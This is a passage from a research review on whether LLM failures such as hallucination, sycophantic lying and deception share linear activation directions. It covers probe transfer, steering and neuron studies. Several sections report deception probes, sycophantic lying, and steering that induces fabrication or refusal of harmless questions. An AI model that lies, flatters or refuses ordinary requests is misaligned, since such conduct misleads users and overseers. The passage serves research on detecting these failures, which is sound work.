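Comparing types at a single layer is especially risky when their signals emerge at different depths. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on its own task. A probe with exactly the same direction would do no better, so poor transfer to arithmetic at that layer would be weak evidence that the directions differ. At layer 25, the arithmetic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of factual statement. Equations and sentences about cities have almost no wording in common, so this is good evidence that they share a truth direction at that depth.

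Cosines have the same problem because a direction estimated from a weak signal is noisy. Suppose recall and arithmetic failures shift activations in the same direction at every layer, in a model with 4,096 dimensions and noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension. At layer 12 the recall shift has length 3 and the arithmetic shift 0.6, and by layer 25 both have length 3. If each type's direction is estimated from 1,000 failures and its own set of 1,000 successes, the expected cosine between the two estimates is 0.15 at layer 12 and 0.52 at layer 25, so a study of layer 12 alone would probably report distinct directions.

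A layer-by-layer comparison avoids this mistake if it reports how well each type's own probe works, how reliable each direction is, and how similar the directions are. Researchers can then limit the comparison to layers where both types have a reliable signal. They can also train a probe at one type's best layer and test it on the other type at every layer, in case the same direction appears at a different depth.

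Mismatched layers don't explain every failed transfer. Lee and colleagues found low cosines between the hallucination directions from three datasets, even though the best layers were close together (12 to 14 in Llama, 14 to 16 in Mistral, and 18 for all three in Qwen). Kumar (2026) tested mismatched layers as an explanation for poor transfer between deception probes and rejected it. In other cases, a single layer seems to miss a signal. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports that combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on one about lying under pressure.

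High similarity between neighbouring layers also doesn't by itself show that distant layers share a direction. In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) computed a direction from answerable to unanswerable questions at each layer. In a Mistral model, the directions at adjacent layers had cosines above 0.99, and they concluded that the same direction is used throughout the network. But a cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees. If the direction turned that far the same way at every layer, it would be almost perpendicular to its starting point after 11 layers. Comparing distant layers directly would show whether the direction stays the same.

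### Difficulty and instructions

Harder statements gave weaker truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list in the counting task from two cities to three, the AUROC of a probe trained on that task fell from almost 1 to about 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little difference. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country, but longer lists usually require counting. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city lists.

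They conclude that task difficulty limits how far truth directions generalize, but they didn't check whether the models could judge the statements correctly. If a model hasn't worked out the count by the last token, there is no truth signal for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, and they acknowledge that length could explain some of the effect.

The prompt also mattered. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For factual statements, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular in many layers to those from the bare statements. They attribute the change to the instruction, but their control experiments suggest that the word "Answer" matters at least as much. Adding only the question barely changed the directions, while adding a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it changed them considerably, though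 less than the full instruction did. The activation at "Answer:" may differ mainly because the model is about to reply.

Unlike the meaningless sentence, the instruction improved transfer. A probe for two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements without the instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting to simpler factual statements. If a study takes recall failures from bare questions and sycophancy from conversations where the user asks for a judgement, the difference in prompts alone could make the directions look separate.

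The models only read these statements, so their own errors may vary with depth in a different way.

### Larger models make errors easier to detect

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested probes that detect claims unsupported by a source text, using GPT-2 and Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. The best layer for a probe tended to be deeper in larger models. Layer 12 of a small model and layer 12 of a large one may therefore be at different stages of processing.

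Lee and colleagues measured hallucination detection in 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for some of the instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests.

| Model | Parameters, billions | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
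| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

They describe the improvement with size as monotonic, which is roughly true for TruthfulQA, but on HaluEval the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did slightly worse than smaller ones. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports a similar overall trend in 12 models with up to 176 billion parameters, with AUROC rising about 5% for each tenfold increase in size.

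Easier detection within a dataset doesn't show whether failure types become more alike or more distinct, because transfer AUROC in the idealised formula depends on both the weighted cosine and the distance between failures and successes. Suppose a small model has an AUROC of 0.865 on every failure type, a large one has 0.979, and the weighted cosine between any two types is 0.3 in both. Transfer AUROC would rise from 0.63 to 0.73, even though the directions are no more similar. If it stayed at 0.63, the weighted cosine in the large model would have to be 0.16.

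Plain cosines can also mislead in the opposite way, because larger models usually have more dimensions and therefore more noise in each estimated direction. If two types have an identical shift of length 3, again with 1,000 failures and 1,000 separate successes per type, the expected cosine is 0.81 with 1,024 dimensions but 0.35 with 8,192. Split-half cosines would fall too, so they can be used to detect this problem.

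Kumar tested deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the probes seemed to work less well in larger models. This apparent effect of size came from narrow training data. After Kumar added more varied writing styles to the data, the probes detected deception almost perfectly at both 4 and 27 billion parameters.

A proper test of size would compute the same table of weighted cosines between failure types in several models from one family. The closest evidence is from two Llama models that Ying and colleagues tested. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter chat model and 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter one. These scores are almost the same, but they cover only two models and one kind of transfer.

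### Training can separate failure types

Training had a larger effect than size in the same experiment. Ying and colleagues also tested the base versions of these models, which had learned to predict text but had not had the post-training that turns them into chat models. The AUROC for detecting sycophantic lying was 0.74 in both base models. The directions for ordinary falsehood and sycophantic lying were also more similar in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood.

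The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why transfer is worse in chat models than in base models. Each base model had the same best layer as its chat version, and transfer was consistently better in the base models across layers. The exact size of the drop does depend on the layer, because transfer was highest in the middle layers and again in late ones for most models.

The evidence from Qwen is less firm. In two pairs of Qwen models, similarity fell after post-training only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly. A strong penalty moves a logistic-regression probe towards the difference of means, so whether post-training separated the types in Qwen may depend on which direction we measure. Ying and colleagues also collected sycophantic lies by sampling models' own answers. If the base and chat models lied on different questions, the different examples could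 account for some of the drop. Having both versions read the same conversations would remove this difference.

Directions generally shouldn't be compared across models, but versions of one model are an exception because they start from the same weights and usually keep nearly the same coordinates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used cosines to compare truth directions in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its official chat version and a separately fine-tuned version. The directions were very similar in all three. Probes trained on the base model scored within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own probes on six sets of statements.

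The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless prompts in each version. They then removed it from the chat model's activations on harmful prompts or added it to the activations on harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
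| Chat version | 1% | 100% |
| Separately fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base version | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly affected refusal in the chat model. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its direction may mostly represent harmful content rather than refusal. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position separately for each version, which could have lowered the cosines between the versions' directions.

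If post-training preserves the truth direction but changes the refusal direction, the angle between the falsehood and refusal directions may be different in a base model and its chat version. Du and colleagues didn't measure that angle.

### Other kinds of model

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can make two easily distinguished errors in visual search, missing an object that is present or reporting one that is absent. Savietto and colleagues showed three such models images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for instance, whether there was a purple heart. They had already computed a direction for each combination of colour and shape. The more similar the direction for the shape in question was to that of another shape in the image, the less accurate the models were.

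The correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. These figures use accuracy averaged over groups of trials, so they overstate how well similarity predicts any single answer. Still, greater overlap between concepts was associated with more misses and more false detections.

The two errors may still not share a failure direction. If the model has a direction for "present", a miss might move the activation one way along it and a false detection the other way. To test this, researchers would have to compare misses with correct detections, and false detections with correct rejections.

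Ruscio and Thompson studied PixArt-Σ, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They gave it 500 prompts involving clocks, written text, counting or spatial relations, which often lead to faulty images, and a matched set of prompts for ordinary scenes. At layer 14, they estimated how many independent directions the activations vary along within a small neighbourhood. The estimate was about 12.5 for the difficult prompts and 5.0 for the ordinary ones.

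They report that uncertain inputs have two to three times as many local dimensions in both diffusion and language models. The ratio is 2.5 in PixArt-Σ but only 1.3 to 1.6 in the three language models for which they give detailed figures. They also treated all the difficult prompts as one group. They didn't test whether failures on clocks, text, counting and spatial relations share a direction, which they could have done by computing a separate shift for each.

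In a Qwen language model, they compared two groups of difficult questions by measuring activations along the direction from answerable to unanswerable questions. Answerable questions averaged −22.5, questions that models often get wrong averaged 93.9, and impossible questions averaged 125.0. The two difficult groups therefore share a component along this direction, although it could partly reflect unfamiliar subjects or unusual wording. The groups are also based on the kind of question, not on whether the model answered it wrongly.

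No study appears to have directly tested for shared failure directions in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many specialized networks. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) combines routing information with other internal measurements to detect hallucinations in two such models. The detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens. The paper doesn't compare types of hallucination, so the detector could be combining several different signals.

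State-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of looking back at earlier tokens, also seem to lack a direct test. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that sentence representations in a small Mamba model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 with one another, even when the sentences were unrelated. A test that uses cosine similarity would therefore have to compare the shift from each success to its matched failure, not average activations.

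## Does a shared signal mean a shared cause?

A signal that accompanies many kinds of model failure may be uninformative about their causes. Similarly, a thermometer detects the many illnesses that cause fever, but lowering the patient's temperature cures few of them. Researchers who report a shared signal may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that one score predicts many failures, that one direction is present in many failures, or that changing the activations along that direction changes many failures.

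A score can predict failures that have no direction in common, as in the earlier example where failures had shorter vectors than successes but the same average. A direction can also be present in every failure without affecting any of them. Suppose the third number in an activation is 1 for every failure and 0 for every success, and no later layer uses that number. A probe could detect failures perfectly, but resetting the number to 0 wouldn't change the output. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues' finding that removing one direction prevents detection isn't evidence that removing it would stop a model from fabricating.

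### One score for six kinds of rewording

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied questions that a model answers correctly until someone rewords them. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and six reworded versions of each, with changes such as adding a red herring or restructuring a sentence. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on about 8% of the reworded versions of questions it had originally answered correctly, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model failed on 7%.

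They predicted these failures from three numbers:

- the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus that of the best wrong answer on the original question;
- the displacement, which is the distance between the activations for the original and reworded questions at a late layer;
- the growth, which is the displacement a few layers later divided by the initial displacement.

A logistic regression on these numbers had an AUROC of 0.953 in Qwen and 0.910 in Gemma, on questions and kinds of rewording that were both absent from its training data. Adding the kind of rewording as an input to the Qwen classifier didn't help.

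Much of this success comes from the margin, which alone scored 0.869 and 0.787. On rewordings from a second dataset, ReClor, the margin alone scored 0.956 and the Qwen classifier scored 0.926, but there were only 15 failures. Displacement and growth do add information, because together they ranked the failure above the success in 81% of pairs of rewordings of the same MMLU question, where the margin is constant. Hu and colleagues chose the layers using these MMLU questions, so the scores may be slightly too high.

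Failures can share dynamics without sharing a direction, because none of the three numbers specifies a direction. Suppose two questions each have a margin of 1, and rewording displaces their activations by 0.5, which later layers triple to 1.5. The wrong answer gains along the first axis for one question and along the second axis for the other. Both questions fail because 1.5 exceeds the margin of 1, so the same rule predicts both failures. But the first needs a correction of (−1.5, 0) and the second needs (0, −1.5), and neither correction repairs the other failure.

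Hu and colleagues show more generally what the lengths leave out. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the displacements at the start and end of the chosen layers, then

$$\delta_b=(1+q)\,\delta_a+r,$$

where $q$ measures the change along the original displacement and $r$ is perpendicular to it. Turning $r$ to another perpendicular direction leaves the displacement and growth unchanged. For example, (2, 0) can become (2, 1) or (2, −1), which are equally long. If the second number favours the wrong answer, the first of these outcomes does harm and the other helps.

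They tested this in Qwen by replacing the direction of $r$ in a failed wording of a question with its direction in a successful one, keeping all lengths the same. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%). Random directions repaired about 39%, presumably because they too replaced a harmful direction. The reverse swap made 34% of successes fail, compared with about 1% for random directions.

### The correction depends on the question

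Hu and colleagues tested whether a correction for one question works on another, using new ReClor questions. For each question, they took the output of the attention component in Qwen's layer 54 on the original version and subtracted its output on the reworded version. They then added this difference, the correction, back while the model processed the reworded version. They showed every question with its answer options in four orders and recomputed the correction for each order.

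| Source of the correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The same question, in the same answer order | 16 of 37 |
| Another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 trials |
| Another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 trials |
| Random directions | 0 of 148 trials |

Each of the 37 failures received four corrections of each kind, giving 148 trials per kind. All the corrections for a given failure had the same length. The failures came from 32 rewordings, of which 28 failed in only one of the four answer orders and none failed in all four. If each rewording added a fixed harmful vector, we would expect its failures to persist when the order of the options changes.

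The comparison in the table is weaker evidence about a shared direction than it appears. The borrowed corrections came from rewordings that hadn't necessarily caused a failure, so in many cases there may have been little to correct. A fairer test would average the corrections from many failures and apply that average to a new failure.

A question's own correction may also contain the answer, since it comes from a run in which the model was right. When Hu and colleagues reordered the options but inserted the attention output from the original order, Qwen chose the old letter in 25% of cases, compared with 0.5% without the insertion. These insertions were typically five times as large as the ordinary corrections. However, corrections with the same letter had a low success rate, which suggests the letter explains only a small part of the repairs.

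The corrections in Gemma had something in common. Their average cosine was 0.47 within a kind of rewording and 0.34 between kinds, far above what unrelated directions would give. But half of these corrections came from rewordings that hadn't caused a failure, so the common part may reflect rewording in general. The common part also wasn't much use for repairs, since corrections borrowed from other kinds of rewording repaired only 5 of 96 trials. When Hu and colleagues kept the part of each borrowed correction that pointed towards the original activation and reversed the rest, they repaired 3 of 96.

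### A direction for unsupported claims

In contrast, *A Single Direction of Truth* reports one direction that transfers between datasets and changes a model's behaviour. An "observer" model reads a passage followed by a sentence that another model wrote. A linear probe on the activation at the final full stop predicts whether the passage supports the sentence. The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles.

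A probe trained on either news set worked almost as well on the other. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, since the score of a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when it was moved from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries to the BBC ones. But this is a narrow test of transfer, because both sets contain news and the same GPT model wrote the sentences in both. It was given one instruction for supported sentences and another that asked for a made-up detail. The probe could transfer by detecting traces of the second instruction, as the paper acknowledges.

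The transfer test covers only the two news datasets. A third dataset, made up of short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, would have made a harder test. A probe trained on these stories reached an F1 of 0.75 on them, but the paper doesn't test transfer to or from them. It finds that the same few layers contribute to the probe's score in all three datasets, but a layer can write along many directions, so the probes could still point in different ones.

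The steering results are harder to interpret than the summary "one steerable direction" suggests. The researchers added the probe's direction to a small Gemma model's activations as the model began to summarise each news article. When they steered strongly towards hallucination, 86% of summaries contained unsupported claims and fewer than 5% were repetitive. Steering equally strongly the other way lowered the share with unsupported claims to 35%, but 84% of the summaries became repetitive.

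A repetitive summary has little room for new claims, true or false. The probe also gave its lowest scores to repetitive text when the researchers ran it on a million unrelated passages. The direction may therefore run from repetition to novelty, with unsupported claims as a side effect. The researchers tested transfer in a 9-billion-parameter model and steering in a 2-billion-parameter one, so no single vector has passed both tests.

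### Detecting a failure without correcting it

Several experiments have found directions that detect failures but don't correct them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated invented from real names perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model fabricate more.

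Steering towards words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot", worked better. That direction detected invented names only weakly, so a direction can change a failure even if it hardly distinguishes failures from successes. It was nearly perpendicular to two directions that did detect invented names (cosines of 0.12 and −0.06). Steering along one of those two after rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction made the model decline 73% of one set of questions about invented things and 60% of another.

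A low cosine between a detector and a control direction does not necessarily predict poor steering. Galeone and colleagues also found one vector that both detected and removed unwanted code markers around the model's output. They computed a second direction from activations for the same behaviour, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first. When many directions can detect a behaviour, the cosine depends heavily on which one the researcher picks.

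Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong trivia answers in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, but adding the corresponding direction at six strengths corrected no answers in any model. The researchers suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that adding it at one layer and one token is too crude.

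The choice of outcome may matter as much. Correcting a town's name takes a different word from correcting a birth year, and no common vector can supply both. A common vector could make the model more cautious in both cases, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes. Even a random disturbance should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a correction rate of exactly zero may also mean that the interventions hardly changed the answers or badly disrupted them.

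Later layers can undo an intervention too. In preliminary experiments for *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a probe using a hallucination direction was about 80% accurate, but removing the direction during generation didn't prevent hallucinations. The model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. Researchers who remove a direction at one layer should therefore check that it stays removed before concluding that the direction has no effect.

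Steering can also damage correct answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) estimates that 88% of the signal separating one kind of medical failure overlaps with computation the model needs for the task. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

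### Shared neurons

The broadest evidence for a common cause comes from individual neurons, the units inside a transformer's feedforward layers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trivia questions a model always answered correctly with ones it always got wrong. They trained a sparse classifier on each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, and it selected less than 0.1% of the neurons. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, these neurons predicted hallucination with 84% accuracy on trivia, 72% on biomedical questions and 96% on questions about invented things. Randomly chosen neurons reached 58% to 65%.

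Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made six models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, drop a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, hallucination, sycophancy and unsafe compliance share part of their cause. However, all four tests count going along with the prompt as the failure, so the results could reflect either a stronger tendency to comply or a weaker ability to notice that something is wrong.

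Different failures can involve the same neurons without sharing a direction. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the same neurons can produce different sums on different inputs. The classifier also measured only the length of each contribution, which is the same whether a neuron adds its vector or subtracts it. Multiplying a neuron's activation amplifies its existing contribution on that input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time. Scaling neurons could therefore change several failures even if no fixed vector would.

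Later tests suggest the neurons are less universal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected neurons separately on three question sets in a smaller Gemma model, and no neuron appeared in all three selections. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron, so, as with Azizian and colleagues' sparse probes, different selections don't establish different causes. All six transfers between question sets also beat chance, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found much weaker transfer in tests of six domains and five models, with an average AUROC of 0.563 between domains, compared with 0.783 within a domain.

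Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons, and accuracy on trivia fell by 2.4 percentage points. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. It may have fallen because some of these neurons support correct answers. Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a nonzero weight in the classifier, while Gao and colleagues selected only those with a positive weight for hallucination.

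### A missing task signal

The shared cause of failures can also be the absence of something. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For example, when a prompt asks for an antonym, some heads produce "opposite". In a Llama model, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average.

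Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and more weakly. Replacing the heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts repaired some of the failures. Sometimes another task interfered. When one of the examples paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, the model named a product's country instead of its producer, answering "America" instead of "Dodge".

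So a weak task signal can cause failures in many tasks, but the missing vector depends on the task. It is the signal for "opposite" in an antonym prompt and the one for "cities" in a prompt about capitals. One head produced words for cities in one task and companies in another. Repairing both failures with the same vector would probably not work, and a researcher who tried it might wrongly conclude that the failures had unrelated causes. This mechanism is only part of the explanation, because the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

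### The same push from different starting points

Steering experiments usually add the same vector at the same strength to every activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a reason this can work on some inputs and fail on others. They moved activations along circles and measured whether the next few layers pushed neighbouring points apart or drew them together. Natural activations lay in separate basins, where the layers drew points together, and barriers separated the basins.

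A push that stays within a basin has little lasting effect, because later layers pull the activation back. Suppose the barrier between two basins lies at 1 along some direction. Adding 1 to an activation at 0.5 takes it across, but adding 1 to an activation at −2 doesn't. Both activations respond to the same direction, but a test at that strength would find an effect on only the first.

Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusal and another for compliance in a Llama model. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They also steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, this left 6.6% of the predicted tokens in another language, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 3.9% for the best possible strength for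 each token. The gain over a fixed strength is modest, and the experiments did not test factual errors or faulty reasoning.

The choice of direction also affects how strong a push must be. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured when a late layer changed substantially. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards a single meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, took effect sooner than rotations towards a mixture of two. In their model of this response, an even mixture of $k$ equally sensitive directions needs a push

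$$k^{1/2-1/p}$$

times as strong as a single one does. With $p = 2$, mixtures are no weaker. They measured a $p$ of about 2.3, which means 5% more for two directions and would mean 16% more for ten. A general failure direction that is really a mixture of specific ones might therefore steer slightly less well, but this couldn't explain why Ying and colleagues' general truth direction pushed answers the wrong way.

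An average can hide effects that differ in sign. Hu and colleagues compared prompts that offered an answer as a hint with prompts that presented the same text as unrelated material, then added part of the difference in activations to runs without the hint. The average effect on the hinted answer's probability was close to zero over 82 mathematics and health tasks, so their planned test failed. But the effect was positive for 27 tasks and negative for 55, and a calculation from the model's gradients predicted the sign for 73 of the 82. They decided to analyse the signs only after seeing the average, so the finding needs a new test. It still illustrates why a steering study should report how many failures it fixed and how many correct answers it made wrong, as well as the average change.
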